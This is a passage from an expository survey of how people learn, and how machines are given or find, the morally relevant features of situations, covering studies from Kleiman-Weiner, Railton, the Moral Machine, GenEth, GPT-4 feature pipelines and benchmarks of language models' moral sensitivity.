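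Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran simulations with 20 people in two groups. The learner saw up to 2,000 choices, mostly by relatives and members of its own group. It learned these people's weights quickly but remained very unsure about the other group's. This is a plausible kind of error, and it resulted from whose choices the learner happened to see.

Learners also have to choose their own weights. In the model, they shift their weights towards those of people they care about and adjust their principles to fit their attachments. Huckleberry Finn, for instance, grows fond of Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and comes to value people his principles had excluded. In one set of simulations, a quarter of each generation formed an attachment to someone chosen at random, and impartial principles became dominant after three generations. When people mostly formed attachments to those they already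 met, the change took around ten generations.

These results show what would happen if people learned in this way, but the researchers didn't test the model on human participants. The model also takes a lot as given. The learner starts with the six relations, can see who is kin and who belongs to which group, and has to infer only the two relations based on cooperation. "Group" can mean nationality, religion or any other affiliation that a culture treats as morally relevant, so the affiliations that count are settled before the learning starts. The model is also told how well off each person is in each situation. It explains how an observer could learn that Joan cares about strangers, but not how Joan saw that the woman on the subway was uncomfortable.

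Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, leaving for later work how people learn what contributes to welfare, what counts as moral, and where the principles come from. They also note that the weights should depend on context. For example, a parent may usually favour their own child but should treat all the children equally when chaperoning a school trip.

### Ethical sensitivity from general learning

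The philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, starts earlier, before children can understand rules. He defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable ability to detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately. This is broader than the moral sensitivity psychologists usually test, because it also includes responding appropriately.

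Infants learn about the world by forming expectations and revising them when something surprises them. Other people are the most important part of that world, and infants can't predict what people will do without some understanding of their minds. By nine months they can work out people's goals from their behaviour, and by twelve to sixteen months they can connect means to goals. Later they learn that people can want different things, have false beliefs and hide their emotions. They also watch how people treat one another and use this to decide whom to imitate.

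By the time adults start explaining morality, children can already recognize agents, intentions and signs of distress. Railton reports that three- and four-year-olds will question an authority's rule if they think it is unfair or causes inappropriate harm. This is hard to explain if children learn what matters only from the rules adults give them.

Railton also argues against explaining language by an innate grammar alone. Infants have to pick out speech from other noise before they can apply a grammar, and the grammar doesn't do that. The same argument applies to moral grammar, because a child can't build one of Mikhail's trees without first picking out the acts and their effects.

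Railton asks whether artificial systems could acquire ethical sensitivity in a similar way. Language systems had already learned much of the structure of language from large amounts of text, without programmers supplying the grammar. Perhaps a system could learn ethically relevant structure from human interaction by the same general methods. He doesn't think the system would need feelings. It could model what people want based on how they behave, and give their goals weight in its own decisions.

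He also suggests that this ability might be so closely tied to general intelligence that it would be hard to remove. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths tend to have trouble with attention, impulse control and predicting bad consequences, even for themselves. He accepts that some manipulative people are intelligent and do well by exploiting others, but replies that exploiting a community is easier than building one that is good at gaining knowledge. That may be true, but skilled manipulators still show that a person can model other people's goals accurately and give them no weight.

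People who learn to predict events also pick up features that don't matter morally. A child in a playground may learn that a classmate's accent predicts who will be bullied, and that tears show who has been hurt. The child still has to learn that only the tears are a reason to help.

### Where the candidates come from

The size principle works only if the learner considers a limited set of rules. Suppose a parent scolded a child four times for hitting, and each time the child had hit someone indoors, before dinner, and with the right hand. If each of these details halves the number of cases, the rule "No hitting indoors, before dinner, with your right hand" covers an eighth as many cases as "No hitting". The size principle then favours the absurd rule by 8⁴, or 4,096 to 1. Partington and colleagues mention the general problem, which is that if every logically possible rule starts out equally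 probable, the best one covers only the examples the learner has seen.

Children don't learn such rules, so they must ignore them or consider them very improbable beforehand, which means they already treat the hand and the hour as irrelevant. An overhypothesis could help, because a child who knows a few rules may have learned that rules rarely mention hands. But it can't help with the first rules a child learns, and the child still needs the concepts used to state them. For example, Nichols's explanation of doing and allowing works only for a child who can already distinguish causing an outcome from letting it happen.

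A more flexible model could build new features out of simpler ones. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that people might learn their principles from a "grammar of abstract knowledge", a set of basic concepts and ways to combine them. From "she took it", "he owns it" and "he did not agree", a learner could construct something close to theft, even if nobody had listed theft as a feature. This feature would be new, but somebody still has to supply the basic concepts, and their combinations multiply as quickly as combinations of facts do.

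The John Templeton Foundation describes a project that uses a related method, Bayesian program learning, to find the "algorithmic moral grammars" behind individual people's choices. The researchers collect audio journals, questionnaires about values, and decisions in hundreds of complex dilemmas. Program learning could reveal much more varied procedures than a fixed formula can. But the dilemmas come annotated with the features needed to tell those procedures apart, so the project will mainly show how people use features that researchers have already identified.

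People sometimes change their minds about whether a feature matters. May thinks many Americans came to accept gay people because a relative or friend came out, and they could not consistently respect that person's relationship while condemning others like it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues discuss a father in this position whose child is gay. In their model, he gives less weight to the group that excludes his child and more to people in general. They point out that he could instead make an exception for his child, or even come to love the child less. The model changes only the weights, so it can't predict which he will do.

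Outcome-based value most clearly explains how a completely unfamiliar fact can become relevant. A girl who cares about her classmates may see nothing moral about peanut butter until she learns that it could kill one of them. Learning about allergies connects peanut butter to something she already cares about, so she doesn't need a new moral rule. Almost any fact could become relevant in this way if she knows what it might cause. This process doesn't explain why she cares about her classmates' lives in the first place.

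## Ways of giving a machine the relevant features

Engineers who want a machine to make moral choices need a set of relevant features before psychologists have explained how people find them. Researchers have taken features from a designer's list, interviews with the public, ethicists, large collections of verdicts, and language models. The choice of source determines who or what decides which facts can affect the machine's answer.

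### A designer's list

The *Moral Machine*, which Edmond Awad and others published in 2018, is an online experiment about self-driving cars. In a typical dilemma, as *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* describes it, a car's brakes have failed and participants choose which of two groups survives. The experiment collected roughly forty million decisions from more than 200 countries, according to *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019).

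The designers chose twenty kinds of character, such as a girl, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog. They also built in six contrasts: humans and animals, young and old, fit and fat, male and female, high and low status, and more and fewer lives. When both groups are pedestrians, 42 numbers describe everything in the scene that could matter. Twenty count the characters on the left, twenty count those on the right, one gives the car's side, and one shows who is crossing legally.

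A closed list of features makes it easy to estimate how much weight people give each one, but it can make a feature look more relevant than people think it is. If two groups differ only in sex, a participant who thinks sex is irrelevant still has to choose one group. Agrawal and colleagues found that participants tended to save women over men and athletes over large people. This shows what influenced their choices, but not whether they would defend choosing that way.

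### Asking the public

Researchers can instead ask people which features should count, as they have done for allocating donor kidneys. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States. They first asked open questions about which facts about a patient should matter and which should not, then asked about further features from a prepared list.

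Almost all participants mentioned age without prompting, and almost all volunteered that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count. They disagreed about many of the other features. Twelve considered the number of dependents relevant, while others thought this was unfair to people without children.

Next, each participant saw three pairs of patients and chose one patient from each pair. The descriptions gave only six features: years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours, years on the waiting list, and serious crimes. So even this method ended with a list of features chosen by a designer. Six participants were unsure of some judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their minds.

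Many earlier models of such choices are linear, meaning they give every feature a weight and add up the results. The interviews suggest that this is too simple, because half of the participants used a threshold or some other non-linear rule for at least one feature. For example, participants knew that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and some counted waiting time only once it reached that range. To them, the difference between four years and six might be decisive while the difference between one and three might mean nothing, but a linear model gives both differences the same weight.

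A modeller can add thresholds fairly easily, but it is harder to handle people who name the same feature and count it for different reasons. Some participants cared about past drinking because it might predict whether the patient would look after the new kidney, and others because they held patients responsible for their illness. If a patient stopped drinking ten years ago, the first concern largely disappears but the second remains. A model with a single entry for "past drinking" would treat these two features as one.

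People can also change their minds during an interview, as four participants did. Keswani and colleagues took two of the pairs from an earlier study in which many people gave different answers on different occasions. A list based on one interview may therefore record an opinion the participant is still forming.

### Cases that ethicists agree on

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, think machines should follow principles that ethicists have agreed on. Their website, Machine Ethics, proposes starting with cases on which there is general agreement and working out the relevant features from those. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a program that helps ethicists do this:

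1. An ethicist enters a type of dilemma with two possible actions. In the main example, a car can either take control from its driver or leave the driver in control.
2. The ethicist enters a case and specifies which action is better. The ethicist also names the relevant features and rates how far each action has them.
3. The program subtracts the worse action's ratings from the better action's.
4. The program starts with a rule so permissive that it prefers every action to every other. It tightens the rule until it fits all the verdicts entered so far.
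5. If two cases have the same ratings but opposite verdicts, the program detects a contradiction. The ethicist then has to add a feature or use finer ratings, unless one of the verdicts was wrong.

Two of the Andersons' cases show how the rule develops. The numbers are how much better the preferred action does on each feature.

| Case | Better action | Staying in lane | Respecting the driver's autonomy |
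|---|---|---|---|
| The driver changes lanes to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | 0 | +2 |
| The driver drifts in and out of the lane for no visible reason | Take control | +2 | −2 |

From these cases, the program learns that an action is preferable if its score for staying in lane is at least +1, or if both scores are at least −1. The rule fits both verdicts and neither of their opposites. It also applies to combinations of scores that the ethicist has not entered.

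A contradiction can reveal a missing feature. Suppose an ethicist rates cases only on autonomy and speeding. One driver is speeding for no good reason, so the car should take control. Another is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, so the car should not. If the ethicist gives both drivers the same ratings, the program will detect that cases with identical ratings have opposite verdicts. The ethicist can fix this by adding a feature for preventing harm to people.

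Checking for consistency usually requires a list of relevant features, but GenEth starts with the verdicts and treats an inconsistency as a sign that the list may be incomplete. The ethicist, not the program, then has to work out which feature is missing, in this case by realizing that the hospital matters.

After six driving cases, the rule favoured staying in lane, avoiding collisions and harm, and preventing speeding unless the driver might be trying to save a life. The Andersons then tested rules from four domains on five ethicists. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88 percent) matched the program's.

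That figure needs qualification. Sixty percent of the questions came from cases the program had trained on, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with every answer. The other four agreed 95 times out of 112, or 85 percent. The Andersons expect a better result if the questions bring out the ethical features more clearly, but the ethicists would then have less identifying to do themselves.

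To apply the finished rule, the machine also needs another part that detects each feature in a real situation. In the hospital example, the clue is the destination in the car's navigation system. A driver rushing an injured friend to a nurse's house would have an equally good reason to speed, but the destination would not indicate it.

### What a simple model fails to predict

Agrawal and colleagues looked for features in the verdicts themselves, using about 15 million Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians. They note that a straightforward description of these dilemmas allows more than 11,000 three-way combinations of facts, and larger combinations could matter too. Instead of testing them all, they used a method called *scientific regret minimization*:

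1. Train a neural network to predict people's choices, without telling it how the facts should combine.
2. Fit a simple model whose parts a person can understand.
3. List the dilemmas in which the two models' predictions differ most.
4. Have a researcher look for something these dilemmas share and add it to the simple model as a new feature.
5. Repeat until the simple model predicts about as well as the network.

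The simple model started with a weight for each kind of character and two penalties, one for saving a group by swerving and one for saving people who are crossing illegally. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human is worth 1.5 and a dog 0.5, and that the penalties are 0.6 and 0.8. If the car has to swerve to save a human who is crossing illegally instead of a dog, the human's side is worth 1.5 − 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.1. The model converts the difference between 0.1 and the dog's 0.5 into a 40 percent chance that a participant saves the human.

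The real model made this kind of mistake. In the dilemma where the two models differed most, it predicted that 70 percent of participants would let the human side die. The network predicted 27 percent, and 30 percent actually did. The researchers concluded that people have a separate preference for saving humans over animals. If we add this preference to the invented example with a weight of 1.5, the chance that a participant saves the human rises to 75 percent.

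It may seem odd to compare the simple model with another model and not directly with people's choices. The reason is that the choices in any one dilemma are noisy. Let *y* be the observed result, *f* the true underlying tendency and *g* the simple model's prediction. Then

average of (*y* − *g*)² = average of (*f* − *g*)² + σ²

where σ² is the amount of noise. The largest differences between the simple model and the data may therefore come mostly from noise. In one dilemma, 99 percent of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, the figure was between 11 and 26 percent. A researcher who started with the 99 percent result would have gone looking for a reason why people prefer cats. With enough data, the network's predictions can be closer to *f* than the individual results are.

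The first new features, about humans and animals and about age, were contrasts the designers had built into the experiment. Agrawal and colleagues then added all six of the designers' contrasts. Later rounds produced features outside these six, such as whether one side included a pregnant woman or a doctor. Some features depended on combinations of facts. For example, participants penalized children less for crossing illegally, but they were less lenient if an adult was with the children.

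Agrawal and colleagues tested some of these findings in new experiments. When people chose between saving a human and a dog, they saved the human 11 to 28 percent less often if the human was a criminal. Three of the four effects the researchers predicted about children crossing illegally were statistically significant.

The features raised the simple model's accuracy only slightly, from 75.6 to 76.8 percent, but this was enough to match the network. The method is more useful for finding out what people respond to than for improving predictions. It still depends on a person to recognize what a list of dilemmas has in common. Agrawal and colleagues consider this an advantage, because networks can pick up irrelevant clues. Some networks trained to read medical images had relied on which hospital the images came from.

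### Asking a language model

A language model can name features without a new survey or panel of ethicists. Kwon and colleagues tried this in 2024 with GPT-4 on *MoralExceptQA*, Jin and colleagues' collection of rule-breaking cases, with 66 about queues, 54 about a neighbour's property and 28 about the summer-camp pool. Kwon and colleagues built three pipelines.

In the first pipeline, GPT-4 chose the features:

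1. The researchers gave GPT-4 all the cases about one rule and asked which information mattered most across them.
2. GPT-4 listed the features and chose a format for each, such as yes or no, or a scale from −50 to 50.
3. In a separate chat for each case, GPT-4 gave a value for every feature on its list.
4. The researchers fitted a linear regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce people's judgments from those values.

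The second pipeline took its features from the original psychological studies, but still got their values from GPT-4 and their weights from a regression. The third put GPT-4's values into models from those studies, and again used a regression for the pool cases.

| Method | F1 | Accuracy | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 83.2 | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| Features from GPT-4, with regression | 83.6 | 83.3% | 0.10 |
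| Features from theory, with regression | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| Features from theory, with theory-driven models | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| People's own estimates, with theory-driven models | 88.3 | 88.1% | 0.08 |

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a method matched the majority's verdict. F1 is a score out of 100 that reflects both false alarms and misses. On both measures, the pipelines did about as well as GPT-4 alone, whose accuracy varied by more than three points depending on the question's wording.

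Mean error is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of people who accept an act. The pipelines did much better on this measure, cutting the error from 0.29 to about 0.10. If 60 percent of people accept an act and a model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.98, the model gets the majority verdict right but has an error of 0.38. So the pipelines mainly improved predictions of how divided people would be.

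Much of that improvement may come from the regression rather than the features. The regression was fitted to people's judgments of these cases, which GPT-4 alone did not have. The paper's description of the pipelines mentions no held-out test cases. With only 28 pool cases, a regression with several features could fit these judgments well but predict new ones less accurately.

GPT-4's list of features overlapped considerably with the researchers' own. In the property cases, it also included the threat to Hank's son, which the theory's formula leaves out. However, GPT-4 saw all 54 property cases together. They use only 62 different words in total and differ mainly in what the stranger offers or threatens and what damage he wants, so even a reader with little moral understanding would find most of the relevant features by comparing them.

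Telling a language model what to consider doesn't always help. Jin and colleagues wrote a series of questions, based on contractualism, to guide a model towards a verdict. The questions raised an older model's F1 score from 53.9 to 64.5. When Kwon and colleagues used the same approach with GPT-4, its score fell from 83.2 to 67.0.

### When better estimates make worse predictions

Kwon and colleagues also tested the third pipeline on the overfishing story. GPT-4 alone got only half of the verdicts right. The theory-driven model got them all right, with a mean error of 0.13 when it used GPT-4's estimates and 0.06 when it used people's.

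GPT-4's estimates were closer than people's to what the experimenters had intended. It reproduced the sudden collapse of the fish population, whereas people expected things to get worse as the number of hook users approached the limit.

Suppose the limit is seven users and six people want the hook. GPT-4 might rate the outcome at 10, the same as if nobody used it, while people rate it at 8. With the constants used earlier for the fishing formula, the model would predict from GPT-4's rating that 88 percent of people accept the act, and from people's rating that 50 percent do. If people are judging by their own expectations, the second prediction will be better even though it relies on a less accurate rating. To predict human judgment, a machine must account for how people misjudge a feature as well as which features they use.

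These results come from a version of GPT-4 released in March 2023, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent system that starts with people's verdicts and uses a language model to explain them. They had 101 people each judge the acts in 50 of 300 short scenarios by blaming them, supporting them or staying neutral.

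The system first reduces each scenario to its main act, such as lying for personal gain. It then groups scenarios that involve the same act and received similar verdicts. A language model names features that the scenarios in one group share and those in other groups lack. Finally, the system learns how strongly each feature indicates each group, and uses these strengths to predict the verdict.

Morlat and colleagues report that the system matches the majority about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for language models alone. The 30 percent figure is surprisingly low, since random guessing among three answers would be right about a third of the time. They also report that one of the models scored between 41 and 64 percent on its own, depending on the prompt. The system's real advantage may therefore be much smaller than the roughly 30-point difference between the averages.

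One of their examples shows what can go wrong with the features. A farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night, and 59 percent of participants support him. The system records the features "armed attacker", "rural barn" and "late at night". But nothing in the sentence describing the scenario indicates that the stranger was armed or attacking anyone. The barn is in the description, but it may be listed only because it appeared in scenarios that people judged similarly, in which case it could help to predict their verdicts without being anyone's reason for them.

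### The concert queue under each method

All five methods could pick up the most obvious fact about the concert queue, that the person at the back is about to throw up. They would probably miss some of the others:

| Source of the features | Who or what decides | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's list | The researchers | The small child who cannot hold on, unless the researchers think to vary who is waiting |
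| Asking the public | The people interviewed, and whoever shortens their list | The empty toilet upstairs, which is easy to forget when discussing queues in general |
| GenEth | Ethicists who agree on the verdict | The drinking, if ethicists disagree about whether it matters |
| Scientific regret minimization | Whoever recorded the facts, and the researcher who interprets the gaps | Any fact missing from the records |
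| GPT-4 with regression | GPT-4, after reading a set of cases | A fact that matters in a new case but in none of those it read |

The queue study's method is better than the table might suggest, because broad questions about gains and losses, like those Awad and colleagues asked, can capture facts that nobody listed. For example, someone who knows about the toilet upstairs may rate the sick person's gain lower. But this works only because the participants identify the relevant facts themselves, and the researchers see only the resulting number.

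If nobody had recorded the empty toilet, scientific regret minimization would miss it, but GenEth might not. Suppose 90 percent of people would let the sick person go first when there is no other toilet, and 40 percent would when there is one upstairs. If the two situations are equally common, the neural network and the simple model will both learn to predict 65 percent. Because their predictions agree, the researcher has no reason to look for another feature, and the difference between the situations looks like noise. In GenEth, the same omission could produce two cases with identical ratings and opposite verdicts, so the ethicist would know that something was missing.

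Someone would still have to enter both cases, and a machine already working at the concert may encounter the upstairs toilet before any ethicist thinks of it. A language model could, in principle, make a new list of relevant features for each situation. Kwon and colleagues instead had GPT-4 make one list for each set of cases and then asked about only those features.

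## Whether language models pick out what matters

A language model that lists the relevant features of each new situation has to find them in descriptions that don't point them out. Most tests of models' moral reasoning use pre-packaged cases, so they reveal little about whether models can do this. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, describe five editorial moves that produce a pre-packaged case:

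- keeping only details whose moral importance is obvious
- using words such as "steal", "lie" and "save", which already suggest a judgment
- presenting the case as a dilemma, usually with a question at the end
- leaving out eye-catching details that don't matter, such as the weather or a brand name
- relying on readers to assume, as people do in conversation, that whatever the writer mentions is relevant

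A pre-packaged version of the concert queue might read: "A woman is about to be sick, and five people are ahead of her in the queue for the only toilet. Is it wrong for her to push in?" A less packaged version might read: "The band has just gone off. Six people are standing outside a door with a brass handle, and two of them are arguing about parking. The woman at the back, in a green jacket, has a hand over her mouth and keeps looking at the door." Readers of the first version can immediately weigh her need against the delay to the others, while readers of the second must first work out why the woman has a hand over her mouth and ignore the argument about parking.

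### What most tests leave out

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral abilities of language models. Of these, 23 tested whether models respond to the relevant features of a case. Some did this only indirectly, by changing a scenario and checking whether the answer changed. Snoswell and colleagues judged that only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and required them to extract the relevant details. Only three tested whether models can tell when they need more information.

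All but one of the papers asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the models' answers with a reference answer, such as the majority view of a crowd. But models, like people, can reach the same verdict because of different features. A model's verdict may also depend on something that isn't a feature of the case. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

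Researchers who look inside models have a similar problem with loaded words. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) discusses the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model has to complete. The prompt has moral content, asks for a judgment and contains the cue word "stealing". In all 14 models studied, copying the output of some internal components from one version of a prompt into another changes the moral answer. Such a component might be responding to the theft or just to the word "stealing". To find out, researchers need prompts that separate the two, such as one in which somebody takes medicine off a shelf and leaves without paying.

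### Removing the cues

Kilov and colleagues ran one experiment with pre-packaged cases and another without them. The first used twelve cases from published collections, including one in which a man named Heinz cannot afford the drug that would save his dying wife. Six language models answered all the cases, and 22 lay people answered three each. For each case, both models and people named up to five features that the main character should consider, said how important each one was and why, recommended an action, and listed anything else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

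For the second experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite stories from an unpublished collection, removing morally loaded language and surrounding the relevant features with irrelevant details. A moral philosopher then selected the best twelve. In one of them, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. It is a warm day, a train passes and dogs bark. Boxes and bags cover the floors, and the family's three children are thin and have holes in their clothes. Ethan reports that the home isn't suitable. He also describes what he saw to his boss, who tells him not to tell anyone else. The story never mentions neglect, so readers have to realize for themselves that the children may need help.

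The researchers summarized the comparisons by giving each model a number, β, which is 0 if raters like its answers exactly as much as the lay people's. The chance that a rater prefers the model's answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

For naming features in the new cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a β of −0.35, which means a 41 percent chance. The table converts the other statistically significant results the same way.

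| Model | Chance of beating the lay answer, published cases | Chance of beating the lay answer, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In the published cases, four models were better than lay people at naming features, and none were worse. In the new cases, three were worse and none were better. On the later tasks in the new cases, raters saw no significant difference between models and lay people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions, and they thought Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than lay people at saying what further information would help. We would expect this pattern if the models reason well about features but sometimes fail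 to find them.

However, the lay answers were not typical. In the first experiment, the researchers used the best of four to six lay answers for each case, favouring extensive and persuasive justifications. In the second, they selected lay answers in a similar way but used each model's first answer. The 41 percent therefore comes from comparing Claude with the best of several people. Claude might have matched or beaten a person chosen at random.

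Professional philosophers also answered the new cases, and raters didn't prefer their answers to the lay people's on any of the five tasks. Philosophers may be no better at noticing what matters in everyday situations, but the raters were members of the public and may not have recognized a better list. The raters also didn't agree very closely with one another. On average, 73 percent of them sided with the majority on an item, compared with the roughly 64 percent expected if eight or nine raters chose at random.

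Kilov and colleagues did not control for style, so raters may have been reacting partly to how the models write. Style alone wouldn't explain why Claude did well in one experiment and badly in the other, unless the two groups of raters had different tastes. They may have, since most raters in the first experiment lived in the United States or Canada and most in the second lived in Britain. The lay answers were also new, and the published cases may have been in the models' training data. Any of these differences could have contributed to the models' decline. A cleaner test would show the same raters the same situations with and without the cues.

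### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Chiu and colleagues, tests models' reasoning in more detail. Philosophers wrote criteria that a good analysis of each dilemma should meet, and a language model checks whether a response meets each one. In one dilemma, a student wants to take a German shepherd to college, and one criterion is that the response "honestly assesses" whether a small dormitory room is suitable and humane for a large dog. A response that never considers the dog's welfare will fail this criterion, so criteria like it test whether models identify morally relevant features.

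According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the benchmark has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria. Models met 77.5 percent of the criteria about avoiding harm but 41.5 percent of those about logical reasoning. Chiu and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's scale and its results in maths, coding and science don't predict how well it does.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think these results make models look worse than they are. (Lazar also worked on the experiments with the cat rescue, so he is not a habitual optimist about models.) They point out that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed what an analysis should cover, while the models wrote an analysis, and a good analysis needn't mention everything relevant. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write criteria too. They then had the benchmark's marking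 model check whether each of the philosophers' points appeared in the model's list. They did this for 100 dilemmas:

| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's list | Score for the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
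| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The last four are small, older models, yet their lists covered nearly as many of the philosophers' points as the leading models' lists. Llama 3.1 8B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify most of the relevant considerations. Another explanation is that the measure is too lenient to distinguish good lists from mediocre ones.

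The second explanation is worth taking seriously because the marking model checked whether the list expressed the point behind each criterion, and a general entry such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" might get credit for many specific points. Scoring each list against the criteria for a different dilemma would help test this. If a list about the German shepherd captured half the points about a disputed scientific paper, much of the 86 percent would reflect advice that fits any dilemma.

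The measure also doesn't penalize irrelevant entries. A model that listed all twelve facts about the concert queue, including the jacket and the surname, would capture every relevant one. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria for each and the philosophers wrote about 23. List length can't fully explain how many of the philosophers' points the models captured, though, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about as many criteria as the philosophers and still captured 84 percent of their points.

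A comparison of wording gives a much lower figure. Across 500 dilemmas, a program that measures text similarity found a close match in the models' lists for 54 percent of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that the same point can appear in very different words, so this figure is probably too low. The true share is likely between 54 and 89 percent.

### What the models add

Zhu and Lazar also looked for points that appeared only in the models' lists or only in the philosophers' lists. They used 100 dilemmas where the models seemed to have missed unusually many points, which favoured the philosophers. Even there, eleven models' lists contained 5,748 points that the philosophers' lists lacked, while the philosophers' lists contained 2,542 that the models' lists lacked.

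However, many of the models' extra points aren't features of a case. Zhu and Lazar classed 2,559 of them as practical wisdom or framing, which includes connecting the reasoning to the conclusion and presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. Another 829 concerned uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective. In the categories closest to morally relevant features (consequences, duties and roles), the models' advantage nearly disappears, with 1,448 added points to the philosophers' 1,330.

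The philosophers' list and GPT-5.4's differed on a dilemma in which a music journalist has to decide whether to write about a much-loved band after credible allegations against its singer. The philosophers mentioned that another journalist might write the article anyway, and that the rest of the band may be blameless. GPT-5.4 left out both points but included that the journalist's lifelong love of the band could bias the decision. All three considerations are relevant, so a test that treats the philosophers' list as complete will penalize a model for including one they overlooked.

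### Making the criteria more general

The philosophers' wording explains some of the low scores. Zhu and Lazar matched 5,181 pairs of criteria, one from a philosopher and one from a model, that made roughly the same point. The same responses met the philosopher's version 81.4 percent of the time and the model's version 89.4 percent. One response about the German shepherd passed a criterion about considering whether the dormitory suited the dog but failed the matching one about assessing this "honestly". The response did identify the relevant feature, so its failure on the second criterion is weak evidence about feature identification.

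The benchmark's instructions require each criterion to cover something that most good responses would include, but GPT-5.4 judged that many criteria were too specific. Zhu and Lazar then replaced 44 percent of the 11,450 criteria with more general ones, after a second model had reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent.

This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid marking down a good analysis for taking a different approach. It is less helpful for testing whether a model identifies what matters in a particular case. In a case about a person who has refused medication, one original criterion required the response to explain that the refusal leaves their therapist without a clear way forward. The new version requires it to address the practical implications of declining medication, including for future care. A model can meet the new version without identifying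 the therapist's difficulty.

The revised test also hardly distinguishes between models. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 90.2 percent and Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scores 89.0. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that small models have enough knowledge to do well. That may be true for these dilemmas, but when nearly every model scores about 90 percent, we can't tell which would do well on harder ones. Nobody asked people to write the analyses, so, as Zhu and Lazar point out, we also can't say whether meeting 60 percent of the original criteria is better or worse than a person would do.

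### Irrelevant stories

People who identify relevant features also have to ignore irrelevant ones. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They added short stories or pictures that had no bearing on the question. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. In one set of tests, four models chose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run driver.

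In clear-cut cases like that one, unpleasant stories made all four models less likely to choose the action that follows the moral rule. The largest drop, and the paper's most striking result, was in one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, where the probability fell by more than 30 percentage points on average. But pleasant and neutral stories lowered that model's probability too, and unpleasant stories did not lower the probability by much more than 10 points compared with neutral ones in any model. So most of Llama's drop seems to have come from reading any extra story, whatever its mood.

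Unpleasant stories also tended to make models more critical of other people. After reading them, Qwen3-4B was more than 20 percentage points more likely to call an everyday act wrong. GPT-4.1, the only one of the four models that isn't small, showed no significant effect in these tests. The questions averaged 57 characters and the stories 941, so the models read over sixteen times as much irrelevant text as relevant.

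Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made some of them worse. Letting them reason before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Qwen3-4B's written reasoning suggests one cause. After a story about a messy roommate, it considered whether the experience had put the user in a bad mood and what someone in that mood would be likely to do. The story is relevant to predicting behaviour, and the model was partly doing that instead of answering the moral question.

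People make similar mistakes. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which pleasant smells, such as that of cinnamon rolls, made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. If those findings are sound, a theory of how people identify morally relevant features should predict such effects, and a program that copied people exactly would show them too.

These experiments measured verdicts and probabilities, so they don't show which features the models identified. A model given a description of a foul smell might still identify that the hit-and-run victim is hurt but give the injury less weight.

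### Whether the list of features changes

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, directly examined which features models identify as morally relevant. They wanted a test that needs no human answers for comparison, because these are expensive and survey participants increasingly use AI to write them. They also wanted to avoid using one language model to mark another, since the marker would need the ability being tested.

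Their solution relies on a simple idea. If a change to a case makes no moral difference, then a model that identifies the relevant features should list the same ones before and after. The test goes like this:

1. GPT-5.4 writes short cases about different moral concerns, from which the researchers select 1,000.
2. The researchers make noisy versions of each case by adding irrelevant details, one of Shaw and colleagues' stories, or an unrelated chat.
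3. Each model lists all the morally relevant features of the original and of each noisy version.
4. A separate program turns each feature into a string of numbers that represents its meaning. It finds the closest match for each feature in the other list and averages the similarities.

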